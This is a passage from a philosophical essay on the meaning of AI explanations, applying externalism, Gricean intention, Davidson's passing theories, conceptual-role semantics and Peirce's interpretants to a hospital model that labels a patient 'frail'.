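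Even people with similar training disagree when the question is specific enough. For *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently judged descriptions of 40 features that sparse autoencoders had found inside a model. They agreed on whether the description was plausible in 37 cases, but on the label for a relation in only 28. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

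$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ the rate expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Kappa was 0.826 for plausibility and 0.576 for the relation labels. Two researchers can't tell us how far researchers in general differ. Nor does their agreement that a description is plausible show that they understood it in the same way.

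Labels can also conflict when no one disagrees about meaning. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines labels for bird photographs. Researchers use these labels to train models that first predict features with human names and then predict the species from those features. Labels for individual photographs matched the labels for the species in only 82–84% of cases, and discarding the annotators' less certain answers barely raised that figure. A typical cause is that the bird's pose or the camera angle hides a feature that the species has. An annotator who marks a red belly as absent because the bird has its back to the camera may mean the same thing by "red belly" as everyone else.

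Some image classifiers explain their choice of species by matching part of a photograph to a similar patch from a training image, so the explanation depends on what people judge to be similar. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four methods of visual explanation with nearly 1,000 participants and found that people's judgements of similarity differed from the similarity calculated by models that use such patches. The study compared people with models, but the results for finches and seals suggest that people would also differ from one another about which patches match.

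### Associations, beliefs or meanings?

If two people disagree about whether a seal is more similar to a penguin or a whale, their similarity ratings alone can't show why. They may have different associations, which Gottlob Frege called ideas and distinguished from a word's sense. For example, one may think of ice and the other of mammals. They may have different beliefs, for instance if one of them doesn't know that whales are mammals. Or they may mean different things by "seal", so that some animals are seals in one person's sense and not in the other's.

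The feature questions have a similar problem. People who disagree about whether finches are smart may have different beliefs about finches or different standards for "smart", as Marti and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that on several theories of concepts, a word's meaning depends on the features people connect with it. On such a theory, different answers would be evidence that people mean different things by "finch", but the experiment alone doesn't show that they do.

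*Avoiding Conflict* also points out that matching ratings don't prove that two people share a concept. The hospital's two clinicians might both rate frailty as more similar to weakness than to deafness and still disagree about whether the 83-year-old patient is frail.

*Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) distinguishes a concept's intension, the properties that determine what belongs under it, from its extension, the things it applies to. Questions about similarity and features give indirect evidence about intension, while asking people to classify cases tests extension. Some of the clearest evidence of different meanings comes from a classification study by Suessbrick, Schober and Conrad (2000), described by Duan and Lupyan, which followed up a survey question about whether people had smoked at least 100 cigarettes in their lives. It found that 23% of respondents had counted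 only cigarettes they finished, while 54% had counted any cigarette from which they took a single puff. Two people with identical smoking histories and perfect memories could therefore give different answers. Across 37 concepts, only 51% of respondents chose the majority interpretation.

A similar experiment could test what people mean by "frail". Researchers would first collect similarity ratings, then ask the daughter, the clinicians and many others to sort borderline patients from short descriptions. Everyone would then receive the same full facts about each patient and sort the patients again. Finally, participants would read a definition and say whether their earlier answers were mistaken or they use the word differently.

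| Source of the difference | Sorting from short descriptions | Sorting with the full facts | After reading a definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associations | Same answers, despite different similarity ratings | Same answers | Same response |
| Beliefs about the patients | Different answers | Same answers | Same response |
| Incomplete grasp of a shared meaning | Different answers | Different answers | Those whose answers conflict with it say they were mistaken |
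| Different meanings | Different answers | Different answers | Some say they use the word differently |

The researchers should measure how easy people find an explanation separately from how accurately they understand it, as *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did with 316 participants. They should also repeat the sorting a week later, because people can settle on an arbitrary reading at the start of a session and stay consistent only until it ends.

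Participants might accept a definition only to please the experimenter. To check for this, the researchers could give some of them an invented definition, such as one that counts patients as frail if they wear glasses. People who accept that as readily as the Fried phenotype are merely complying. The more interesting comparison is between participants given the Fried phenotype and those given the Rockwood index. If each group accepts its own definition and rejects the invented one, people defer to medical experts about what "frail" means, but the experts have given them different definitions.

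## Could an explanation mean the same to everyone, whatever they have in mind?

People who let a doctor correct their use of "frail" behave as though the word already had a meaning that didn't depend on what they had in mind. Gottlob Frege argued in 1892 that words do have such meanings. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both stand for Venus, but astronomers had to discover this. Frege concluded that an expression has both a reference, the thing it stands for, and a sense, the way it presents that thing. He separated both from the idea, which is the images and feelings the expression calls up in one person's mind.

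He compared reference, sense and idea to looking at the Moon through a telescope. The Moon is the reference, the image formed by the lens inside the telescope is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is the idea. The image in the telescope shows only one side of the Moon and depends on where the telescope stands, but several observers can use it. Each observer has their own retinal image.

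When the hospital's screen shows the word "frail", the patient's daughter may picture a fall on the stairs while a clinician pictures a device for measuring grip. These pictures are what Frege called ideas, and the two people can have different ideas yet understand the word in the same way. But they may also understand it differently. Frege conceded that speakers attach different senses to "Aristotle", since one may think of him as Plato's pupil and another as a man born in Stagira. He tolerated this in everyday language as long as the reference stayed the same, but he did not explain what keeps it the same.

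### Twin Earth

In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), Hilary Putnam argued that Frege and most later philosophers had relied on two assumptions that can't both be true. One is that knowing a word's meaning is a matter of being in a certain psychological state. The other is that the meaning determines the extension, or what the word applies to. Putnam takes "psychological state" narrowly, so that being in one doesn't require anything outside the person to exist. If $s$ is a speaker's psychological state, $m$ the meaning they attach to a word and $e$ the word's extension when they use it, the assumptions together imply that

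$$s_A = s_B \;\Rightarrow\; m_A = m_B \;\Rightarrow\; e_A = e_B.$$

Two people in the same state must therefore be talking about the same things. Frege insisted that senses are abstract and public, but this does not affect the argument, because grasping a sense is still a psychological state.

Putnam's counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like Earth except that its lakes and rivers contain a liquid with a long chemical formula, which he abbreviates as XYZ. The liquid looks and tastes like water, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, nobody on either planet knew enough chemistry to tell the two liquids apart. An English speaker on Earth at that time and a counterpart on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue, but the first speaker's word "water" would have applied to H₂O and the second's to XYZ, so $s_A = s_B$ while $e_A \neq e_B$.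 Putnam therefore gave up the assumption that a speaker's psychological state settles the meaning, while keeping the link between meaning and extension.

The argument works only if "water" had the same extension in 1750 as it has now. A critic could say that the word then covered any clear, drinkable liquid found in lakes, including XYZ, and that chemists later narrowed it. Putnam replies that people who point to a glass and say "This is water" presuppose that the liquid in it is the same as most of what the speakers around them call water. If the glass turns out to hold gin, they withdraw the definition. Whether something is the same liquid is a theoretical question that may take any amount of research to answer. An English speaker of 1750 who tasted XYZ and called it water would have been sincere but mistaken, and a chemist a century later could have explained the mistake without changing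 the word's meaning.

### The division of linguistic labour

Often only some people have the relevant knowledge. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, and that his concepts of the two were exactly the same. Yet his word "elm" still applied to elms. If he had called a beech an elm, he would have been wrong about what his own word applied to.

Putnam's explanation is that communities divide linguistic labour as they divide other work. Some people wear gold rings, some sell them, and a few can test whether a metal is gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but most can rely on the experts for the test. Putnam compared such words to a steamship, which needs a crew, and complained that philosophers had treated all words like hammers, which one person can use alone. He thought that some words, such as "chair", don't depend on experts, and that "water" didn't before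 the rise of chemistry.

"Frail" seems to have changed in a similar way. English speakers used the word for centuries without consulting an expert, and many still do. But clinicians now have tests for frailty, and most people who hear the word on a hospital ward could not carry them out.

### Arthritis in the thigh

Putnam's examples mostly concern substances and species, and involve speakers who lack knowledge. In *Individualism and the mental*, Tyler Burge (1979) described someone who misunderstands a word outright, and drew a conclusion about thoughts as well as words.

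He begins with a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles and that stiff joints are a symptom. The patient also believes that it has spread to his thigh. When his doctor tells him that arthritis is by definition an inflammation of the joints, he is surprised, drops the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.

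Burge then changes only the patient's community. The patient's body, pains and history of hearing and saying the word stay the same. But doctors, dictionaries and informed laypeople in this other community also use "arthritis" for other rheumatic ailments, including the one in his thigh, so his use of the word is correct.

Burge argues that in the second case the patient has no beliefs about arthritis, because neither "arthritis" nor any other word he knows means arthritis. The patient's beliefs therefore differ between the two cases even though his inner history is the same, and only the social surroundings can account for the difference. Burge calls this position anti-individualism. In *Interview With Tyler Burge* (Burge and Muñoz-Suárez, 2014), he describes it as the view that what makes many mental states the kinds they are depends on relations to the physical, or in some cases the social,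 environment.

The last step is disputed. An opponent can say that the patient had a broader concept all along, call it "tharthritis", and that his belief about his thigh was true. The patient's reaction counts against this, because if he had meant tharthritis, the doctor's remark about joints would have given him no reason to change his mind. It is less clear that his mistake was about language. He may have had a false belief about the disease, as someone might wrongly think that measles affects only children. He was wrong about his thigh in either case, but if his mistake was about the disease, it is harder to separate learning what "arthritis" means from learning about arthritis.

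Philosophers still disagree about *externalism*, the view that meaning depends partly on factors outside the speaker, although Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025), "We're all externalists now." McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, argues that Burge's example doesn't come close to showing what both supporters and opponents have taken it to show, and in particular doesn't establish that all general terms have meanings that depend on the speaker's surroundings. Externalists also disagree about whether meanings are in the head. Putnam wrote that they "just ain't in the head". A review of Burge's essays, *Foundations of Mind*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls this misleading, because on Burge's view meanings are in the head and the outside world helps determine which meanings they are.

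Both arguments separate what a word applies to from what a speaker would apply it to. If a word applied to whatever its speaker would apply it to when fully informed about the case, the speaker could make slips but never be wrong about the word. The man who calls the pain in his thigh "arthritis" has made no slip, and he may know everything about the pain. He is wrong because what "arthritis" applies to depends partly on how other people use the word. In the previous section's terms, Marti and colleagues' participants could share one meaning of "finch" while having many conceptions of finches.

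Received meaning still matters. Burge's patient makes the same appointment and points to the same thigh in both communities. To predict what people will do after reading an explanation, we need to know how they understood it, even if a public meaning determines whether they understood it correctly.

### Is the daughter mistaken?

The daughter took "frail" to mean that her mother was unsteady and might fall. Suppose she uses "frail" on the ward as the clinicians do, or at least means to, and their use requires several measured signs, not including unsteadiness. Then she has misunderstood the sentence on the screen. If she repeats it to her brother and adds that this is why their mother needs a handrail, she has also misapplied her own word.

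Her deference does not have to be conscious. Burge's patient had never thought about whose definition of "arthritis" he was using, but he accepted correction, and that was enough. The daughter would be deferring in the same way if she said "Oh, I thought it meant she'd fall" when the doctor explained the tests. If instead she said "Well, I call that frail", she would be using the everyday word, and that use isn't wrong just because it differs from the doctor's definition.

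Even so, the daughter can be wrong about what the screen means. In medicine, "shock" means a dangerous failure of circulation, so a visitor who hears that a patient is in shock and thinks he is upset has misunderstood the nurse. The daughter's everyday sense of "frail" could likewise be correct English and still be the wrong sense for the hospital's sentence. The right sense depends on the practice the explainer relied on. If the developers took the word from a dictionary and never spoke to a doctor, her reading might be right.

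Externalism therefore supports canonical meaning only within a community. Explainees in the same community share a meaning, but meaning can vary between communities, as it does for "water" on Earth and Twin Earth and for "arthritis" in Burge's two communities. A hospital may contain more than one community.

### What a machine means by "high risk"

These arguments are all about human speakers, but Cappelen and Dever's *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) extends externalism to AI systems. Their main example is SmartCredit, a neural network whose output describes a loan applicant as "high risk". Cappelen and Dever think that the system's environment and the society around it determine what this output means, as they do for "water" and "arthritis", and that examining the network's computations is therefore the wrong way to find out.

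Existing externalist theories don't apply directly, since many refer to things only people do. Saul Kripke, for instance, held that a name gets its reference when people first give it to something. Later speakers keep that reference by intending to use the name as the people they learned it from did. A neural network has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means taking a theory that works for people, removing whatever is peculiar to human psychology, and seeing whether something else can play the same role for a machine. For SmartCredit, the training labels could play that role. People labelled past borrowers "high risk", the network learned from those cases, and the labels connect its output to the property of being high risk.

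Training labels are often wrong. Suppose the bank labelled 1,000 past borrowers "high risk" and 100 of them were safe. The network learned from 100 errors if its output means "high risk", but from none if it means "similar to the people this bank labelled high risk". Putnam's remark about gin suggests the first reading, since a few bad samples don't change what a word means when most of the samples are good.

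The hospital's variable is a harder case. Suppose nurses ticked "frail" for 1,000 patients, of whom 850 had come by ambulance and only 400 were frail by either clinical definition. Most of the samples are now bad. If the training cases alone determined the meaning of the output, it would mean something closer to "came by ambulance", and the screen's sentence could be true of a robust man who came in with a broken wrist. That is a strange result for an explanation, because the developers took "frail" from a language the readers already know and displayed it so that they would rely on it. It makes more sense to say that "frail" on the screen means frail, and that the sentence is false of the man with the broken wrist.

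That choice matters because it allows an explanation to be wrong. If a system's words meant whatever its variables responded to, the system could never misdescribe those variables. But the choice gives us only the public meaning of the word on the screen, not the property that the variable tracks.

Cappelen and Dever also suggest that the best interpretation of a system is the one that gives its interpreters the most knowledge. The principle is attractive if "interpreters" means a whole community. If it means whoever is reading, the best interpretation could differ from reader to reader, because a meaning that gives a geriatrician a lot of knowledge may give a relative very little. An externalist who wants a canonical meaning therefore has to take "interpreters" to mean the whole community.

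They also consider that AI systems may become experts in Putnam's sense. If clinicians stopped testing for frailty and deferred to the model, its classifications would help determine what "frail" applies to. The model could still be wrong, as Putnam's experts on gold can be. "Gold" applies to a metal, so a later test can show that they misidentified it. A model that became the authority on frailty could be corrected in the same way, as long as the correct use of "frail" still depended on patients' condition.

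One objection is that the outputs have no content to explain. Cappelen and Dever, who reject this objection, call it "No-Content-Just-Evidence". A forester can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the rings aren't a statement about its age. Similarly, a bank could find that 30% of the applicants whom SmartCredit labels "high risk" default, and use the output as evidence, in Rizzo and colleagues' sense, without supposing that it means anything. The objection seems right about some outputs, such as an unlabelled number that nobody has given a use. It is much less plausible for "high risk because the patient is frail", because people chose those words and meant others to read them as English.

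According to a review in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, the essential premise of *Making AI Intelligible* is that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. The reviewer describes the book's proposals as high-level observations about how an account of AI content should proceed. That description is fair, since the proposals give a reason to look outside the network for the meaning of its outputs but don't give the hospital a procedure for finding out what its variable is about.

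### Rival experts

Putnam's account assumes that the experts agree, but in the hospital, one clinician defers to the Fried phenotype and the other to the Rockwood index. Suppose both clinicians assess the same 100 patients, and the daughter, who has been told only that "frail" is a medical term, says which of them she would call frail.

| Clinical assessment | Patients | Daughter calls frail |
|---|---|---|
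| Frail on both definitions | 22 | 20 |
| Frail on Fried only | 8 | 7 |
| Frail on Rockwood only | 23 | 5 |
| Frail on neither | 47 | 3 |

The daughter is right about 89 patients if we score her against Fried and 70 if we score her against Rockwood. Her understanding is the same either way, and "defer to the experts" doesn't tell us which score to use.

An externalist can treat "frail" as two words with the same spelling, much as Putnam treats the different senses of "rabbit" as different words. Each then has its own experts and canonical meaning. This works if the developers relied on one definition, which they could then display beside the word. If they only meant to use the word as doctors do, nothing determines which of the two words they used.

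Another option is to give "frail" a meaning that is only partly determinate. The word is true of the 22 patients who are frail on both definitions, false of the 47 who are frail on neither, and neither true nor false of the remaining 31. The daughter is then right about 64 of the 69 settled cases, or 93%. But her mother is frail on Rockwood and not on Fried, so the sentence on the screen describing her would be neither true nor false.

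Externalists can also defer to future inquiry. Perhaps both definitions are imperfect tests for a single underlying condition, such as a loss of the body's reserves, just as the look and taste of water were imperfect tests for H₂O. If so, "frail" has always applied to that condition, and both clinicians could turn out to be wrong about some patients. Putnam allows for this when he writes that even the most certain application of a word is open to later correction.

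However, the analogy with water may fail. Putnam also discusses jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Frailty could turn out the same way, or it could be a convenient grouping of problems with no common cause. "Frail" would then have two meanings or no sharp one. Even if there is a single condition to discover, nobody can score the daughter against it until it is discovered. A researcher who has to test an explanation before then still needs to choose a definition, and should say which one.

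### A variable with no experts

Some things inside a model have no name in any language. Suppose researchers find a variable in the hospital's network that is active for 50 patients who share no known diagnosis. The researchers have no experts to consult about it, and there is no established word for it that they could misuse.

In Putnam's water example, there were no experts on the chemistry of water in 1750 either. He remarks that this could be seen as a division of labour across time, with earlier speakers relying on later ones, but he doesn't develop the idea. The researchers could likewise introduce a name, "F17", for whatever property the variable responds to in these 50 patients. The name would then have a canonical meaning before anyone could state it. If a researcher guessed that F17 was poor nutrition and later tests showed that it was kidney disease, the guess would have been wrong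 from the start.

This is possible for water because chemistry can investigate the relation "same liquid". The researchers need a similar relation for F17, and they have several options. They might count two patients as alike if the variable is active for both, if it has the same effect on the predicted risk, or if the patients share the property that causes the activity. Even the last option may leave several candidate properties. If all 50 patients had low albumin, a protein in the blood, and the same laboratory had tested them all, the variable might respond to the protein or to how the laboratory formats its results. The researchers could find out which by changing one in the records and leaving the other alone. Properties that always occur together in the records would be harder to separate. David Lewis held that some properties are more eligible to be meant because they are more natural,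 but philosophers disagree about this.

Even if this succeeded, the doctor would still be given the explanation "high risk because F17 is high". The sentence would be true or false, and everyone who used the name "F17" as the researchers do would mean the same thing by it. But most of them would learn no more about F17 from the sentence than Putnam learned about elms from the word "elm".

### Having the word without the understanding

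If deference is enough to give a speaker the public meaning, speakers can acquire it very easily. The daughter can ask why her mother is at high risk, hear "Because she's frail" and repeat it to the rest of the family. On Putnam's account, her sentence means what the clinician's does. Yet she may fit a handrail when the clinician wanted someone to review her mother's medicines, and she would still pass a test that asked her only to repeat the reason.

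Externalists usually reply that people can have a concept while only partly understanding it. Burge's patient had beliefs about arthritis because he belonged to a community that had the word, and because much of what he believed was true. His mistake about the thigh was a mistake about arthritis, and the doctor could correct it. An externalist can likewise say that the daughter came to understand the same sentence better. If she had given the sentence a meaning of her own, the doctor would have to replace that meaning, and she would not have been even partly right.

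Deferring to experts isn't enough to share their meaning if someone misunderstands a word too badly. Burge considers someone who thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink. We wouldn't say he believes he has been drinking orangutans for breakfast, even if he is happy to defer to zoologists. Similarly, if a relative took "frail" to mean "short of money", it would be odd to credit her with a partial understanding of frailty because she said she meant whatever the doctors meant.

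Externalism supplies the standard for understanding but doesn't say how much understanding an explainee needs, between the fruit drink case and full mastery. The daughter who sorted 93% of the settled cases correctly may understand "frail" well enough to follow a conversation about her mother's care. But the 7% she got wrong could matter a great deal if she has to decide whether to consent to an operation after being told that her mother is too frail to recover without it, or too frail to survive it.

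## Could meaning depend on who speaks and who listens?

The hospital's two clinicians follow different experts on "frail", so telling readers to defer to the experts doesn't settle what the screen means. Readers might instead ask the developers which definition they had in mind. Several philosophers hold that meaning depends on facts about particular people, such as what a speaker intended, rather than on a whole community's usage. They disagree about which people matter, and therefore about who can be wrong and what they can be wrong about.

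### What the speaker intends

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two uses of the verb "mean". It is contradictory to say "Those spots meant measles, but he hadn't got measles." But three rings on a bus's bell can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, because the conductor may have made a mistake. Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second nonnatural. In the hospital, if the variable is high only for patients who came by ambulance, a high value naturally means arrival by ambulance. The word "frail" on the screen has nonnatural meaning, so it can be false of a patient.

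Grice explained nonnatural meaning through intentions. A speaker $U$ means something by an utterance $x$ if $U$ produces $x$ intending that

1. an audience $A$ will come to believe something;
2. $A$ will recognise this intention;
3. this recognition will be part of $A$'s reason for the belief.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of a driver who flashes her headlights at another car at night. She wants the other driver to believe his lights are off, and she expects him to believe it because he sees that she is trying to tell him.

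The first clause is not enough. Someone who leaves another man's handkerchief near the scene of a murder to make a detective suspect that man isn't telling the detective anything. Adding the second clause is still not enough. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he intends her to believe that John is dead and to recognise that intention. But she would believe it whatever she thought of his intentions, so he has shown her that John is dead without telling her.

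Grice illustrates the third clause by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man who sees a photograph of his wife being too familiar with someone else will suspect her even if he came across it by accident. A drawing of the same scene gives him a reason for suspicion only if he thinks the person who drew it meant to inform him and wasn't just doodling. Explanations can work in either way. If the developers give a doctor the records of the patients with the highest values, she can draw her own conclusions, as she could from a photograph. If they write "frail" beside a name, she has a reason to believe it only if she thinks they meant to inform her.

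On this analysis, the target meaning is what the developers intended. If they meant the Fried phenotype, the daughter misunderstood them. The developers can be wrong about the patient or about whether readers will understand them, but they can hardly be wrong about what they intend. Grice counts only their primary intention. If they want the doctor to believe that the patient is frail, and hope that the doctor will then review the medicines, the review isn't part of what they mean.

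This doesn't let them mean anything they like by "frail". Speakers must think their audience has some chance of recognising their intention, and listeners may presume that a speaker means what people normally mean by the same words. When normal use leaves the meaning in doubt, context often settles it, as when a man calls for a pump at a fire and doesn't mean a bicycle pump.

The hospital's sentence is a difficult case because nobody wrote it about this patient; the software assembled it from a word the developers had chosen earlier. Grice saw a similar difficulty in traffic lights. A red light means that traffic must stop, but it would be odd to say that somebody at the council meant this when the light changed. He thought the meaning still referred in some way to somebody's intentions. For the screen, the relevant intention would be the developers' general purpose in choosing the label.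 In 1968 he revised the analysis to say that people who make a statement intend the audience to think they believe it. That version is harder to apply here, since the developers have no beliefs about a patient they have never heard of.

The developers may not have had a definite intention either. If they are asked a year later whether they meant Fried or Rockwood, they may answer sincerely without remembering anything. Grice says that when philosophers explain an unclear passage in their own work, their answer is more like a decision about how to take the words than a memory. A decision the developers make after the doctor has read the sentence can't show that she misread it.

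### Malapropisms and passing theories

Grice hoped to explain public meaning through what people generally intend by their words. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, went further and denied that learned conventions make communication possible. His title comes from Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, whose listeners easily understand that she means "a nice arrangement of epithets" when she says "a nice derangement of epitaphs".

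Davidson is interested in what he calls *first meaning*, the meaning that comes first in a speaker's plan. When Diogenes asks Alexander to stand out of his sun, he may also want to leave posterity a good anecdote. But he can do that only if Alexander takes his words as a request to move, so the request is the first meaning.

Many philosophers hold three principles about first meaning. First meaning is systematic, so people can work out what a new sentence means from its words and structure. Speaker and listener share a method for doing this. They also learned the method in advance, as a set of conventions. Davidson rejects the last principle, and he distinguishes two "theories" to argue against it. These theories describe how people interpret words, but people don't need to be able to state them.

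| | For the listener | For the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Prior theory | How the listener is prepared to interpret the speaker | What the speaker believes the listener's prior theory to be |
| Passing theory | How the listener does interpret the speaker | How the speaker intends the listener to interpret the words |

A listener who has never met Mrs Malaprop has a prior theory on which "epitaphs" means epitaphs. When he hears her, he realises that she can't mean that, notices that the word sounds like "epithets" and takes her to mean epithets. Their passing theories now match, so he understands her. But he couldn't have learned this passing theory in advance, because it may apply only to this remark. He did learn his prior theory in advance, but she doesn't share it. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is what many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

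Conventions are still useful on this view, but only as a guide to how a listener will take the words. Someone ordering coffee from a stranger can do no better than expect the standard interpretation. Davidson holds that "epitaphs" literally meant epithets when Mrs Malaprop used it. A defender of convention can reply that she meant epithets even though her words did not.

Davidson agrees that a speaker can refer to one thing while his words refer to another. If Jones says "Smith's murderer is insane" about a man who didn't kill Smith, Jones refers to that man, but his words refer to the real murderer. Jones still relies on the normal meaning of "murderer" to pick the man out, whereas Mrs Malaprop doesn't rely on the normal meaning of "epitaphs" at all.

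On Davidson's account, speakers have less freedom than Humpty Dumpty claims when he tells Alice that by "glory" he means "a nice knockdown argument". Humpty Dumpty knows that Alice can't guess this, so he can't intend her to understand the word that way, and it doesn't have that meaning. But when a critic brought up Humpty Dumpty, the philosopher Keith Donnellan could end his reply with "There's glory for you" and mean a nice knockdown argument, because his readers had the clues they needed. Speakers can therefore be wrong about what their own words mean if they overestimate the clues they have given.

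Suppose a consultant says "frail" only of patients she thinks would not survive an operation, and her nurses know this. When she calls the 83-year-old frail, the nurses' passing theory matches hers, so her word means that the patient would not survive an operation. A nurse who forgets her habit will misunderstand her. If she says the same thing to a new doctor without hinting at her usage, she may be the one who is wrong about what her word means in that conversation. A dictionary could show only that her usage is unusual. Davidson finds that philosophically uninteresting, but Burge would give the community's usage more weight.

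The developers can't adjust to each reader as the consultant can. The screen shows everyone the same word, and no reader can ask what it means. The daughter is at a further disadvantage because the developers were writing for clinicians. Readers have to rely on their prior theories, and they will understand the word alike only if those theories already agree. Davidson's account therefore fits a conversation on the ward better than the sentence on the screen, where readers must depend more on convention.

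### A word's place in a person's reasoning

Neither Grice nor Davidson lets the explainee's reading set the standard. Conceptual-role semantics comes closer, because it holds that a word's meaning for a person is its place in that person's reasoning. Part of understanding "dog", for example, is being ready to infer "Rover is an animal" from "Rover is a dog". The theory supplies the premise missing from the argument that different audiences give an explanation different meanings. If the daughter infers from "frail" that her mother needs a handrail and the clinician infers that she has a weak grip, the word plays different roles in their reasoning.

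In *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role*, Fodor and Lepore argue that this line of thought leads to absurd results. Let $R_A(w)$ be the set of inferences $A$ is ready to make with a word $w$. If the whole set is the meaning, then $A$ and $B$ mean the same by $w$ only if $R_A(w) = R_B(w)$. Any two people differ in some beliefs about dogs. The difference spreads to other words, because the inferences that give "dog" its meaning involve other words, whose meanings depend on further inferences. No two people would then mean the same thing by what they say. And no one could change their mind, because a sentence they came to reject would no longer mean what it meant when they accepted it.

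That might seem to fit the hospital's two clinicians, who do use "frail" differently. But suppose two doctors both use the Fried phenotype and disagree about whether a patient is frail because one of them misread the grip meter. We would normally say that one of them is wrong, but if every difference in belief is a difference in meaning, they aren't contradicting each other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out the underlying argument in three steps:

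1. Some of a word's inferential properties are part of its meaning.
2. If some of them are, they all are.
3. So they all are.

Someone who rejects the second step has to say which inferences belong to the meaning. That seems to require a distinction between sentences that are true because of what their words mean and sentences that are true because of how the world is. W. V. Quine attacked this distinction in 1951, and philosophers still disagree about whether a workable version exists. Fodor rejected the first step. *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) reports that Fodor thought holism threatened the laws of psychology and led to relativism, which he found deeply offensive.

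Many holists reply that people need only similar meanings. Suppose the daughter infers from "frail" that someone tires easily, might fall, is unsteady and needs a handrail. A nurse makes the first three inferences and also expects a slow recovery from illness. A clinician expects tiredness, falls, a slow recovery and a weak grip. We could measure similarity as the share of inferences that two people have in common:

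$$S(A,B) = \frac{|R_A \cap R_B|}{|R_A \cup R_B|}.$$

The daughter and the nurse share three inferences out of five, or 0.6, and so do the nurse and the clinician. But the daughter and the clinician share only two out of six, or 0.33. If agreement in meaning requires a similarity of at least 0.5, the daughter agrees with the nurse, and the nurse with the clinician, but the daughter doesn't agree with the clinician. Similarity may therefore help each pair communicate without giving all three the same meaning.

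Our counting also relies on an assumption that a strict holist can't make. We treated "might fall" as an inference that the daughter and the clinician share, which assumes that they mean the same thing by "fall". Marti and colleagues made the same kind of assumption about "whale" and "penguin" when they compared people's concepts of a finch.

One repair is to compare inferences by what their words refer to. The daughter and the clinician then share an inference if their uses of "fall" apply to the same events. This makes similarity easier to define, but it relies on a second kind of meaning, reference, which needn't vary with the explainee. Another repair is to consider only the beliefs that matter in the conversation. Someone who offers sugar with coffee and someone who accepts it may have very different beliefs about sugar, but they probably agree that it is sweet.

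Rapaport (2003), in *What Did You Mean by That?*, accepts that no two people ever mean exactly the same thing, and argues that people can ignore small misunderstandings and negotiate the larger ones. He quotes Bertrand Russell, who thought the differences were necessary because travellers couldn't tell people at home what they had seen if words had to mean the same to both. Someone who knows London, for example, attaches more to "Piccadilly" than someone who has never been there. Pessin (1995), in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism*, similarly argues that holism has these problems in principle but avoids them in practice. Kabbach (2024), in *Language against Communication*, proposes a theory of communication that does without shared meaning or objective success. A test based on that theory would have no target meaning against which to score the daughter's understanding.

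Fodor and Lepore also have an argument that doesn't depend on differences between people. The meaning of "brown cow" depends on the meanings of "brown" and "cow" and how they combine, but its role in someone's reasoning may depend on more. Suppose a farmer knows of 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things. Only ten of the cows are brown, and nine of those ten are dangerous. None of the other cows or brown things are. The farmer will think that 0.9% of cows and 0.9% of brown things are dangerous, but 90% of brown cows are. The first two figures don't determine the third. Fodor and Lepore conclude that a word's whole inferential role can't be its meaning. Ned Block, who defends the theory, would answer that a holist can include "dangerous if brown" in the role of "cow".

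If a word's meaning is its role in an individual's own inferences, other people can be wrong about what the daughter means by "frail", but she can hardly be wrong about it herself, because whatever she infers is part of the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if all of someone's beliefs help determine what their words mean, it is hard to see how any of those beliefs could be false. Robert Brandom responds by appealing to the inferences people *should* make. What we should infer about gold's atomic number stays the same even if we make different inferences. The daughter can then be mistaken, but only because the standard no longer depends on her own reasoning.

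### Peirce's three interpretants

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce recognized both a reader's own response to a sign and a standard beyond that response. He called a sign's effect its *interpretant*, and in letters from 1909 he distinguished three kinds. In one example, his wife wakes and asks what sort of day it is, and he answers that it is stormy.

| Interpretant | What it is | "It is a stormy day" | "Frail" on the screen |
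|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | What the sign is fit to convey before anyone interprets it | The vague idea common to different images of a stormy day | What the word allows a competent reader to understand |
| Dynamical | The sign's actual effect on an interpreter | His wife's disappointment | The daughter's plan to fit a handrail |
| Final | What everyone would arrive at if they considered the sign sufficiently | The lessons of the answer | What inquiry would finally settle on |

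Peirce wrote to Victoria Welby that every sign has an interpretability of its own before it has an interpreter, so a label could have an immediate interpretant even if nobody had read it yet. In the framework of Ciatto and colleagues, by contrast, the score $I_A(X)$ is always relative to an agent.

The sign really did lead the daughter to plan a handrail, and that effect can't be wrong in itself. But she is wrong about the sign if what she concludes from it differs from what sufficient inquiry would lead everyone to accept. The clinicians and the developers can be wrong in the same way, so the final interpretant provides a standard for judging the explainer that Grice's analysis doesn't.

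This standard is hard to use because inquiry into frailty may never converge, and because the final interpretant covers more than what a sentence says, as the lessons of the weather report show. A doctor could fully understand and believe "high risk because the patient is frail" even if it were false. If we scored her understanding against what inquiry finally establishes about the patient, we would blame her for the system's mistake. The immediate interpretant is closer to what the sentence says, but it is so vague that both clinicians' readings of "frail" might fit it.

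### The author or the reader

Literary critics often interpret authors they can't question. In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), E. D. Hirsch argued that a text means what its author meant by it, as long as the words can convey that meaning to other people. He distinguished this meaning from the text's *significance*, or how the meaning relates to a reader's own time and concerns. The significance can change while the meaning stays the same.

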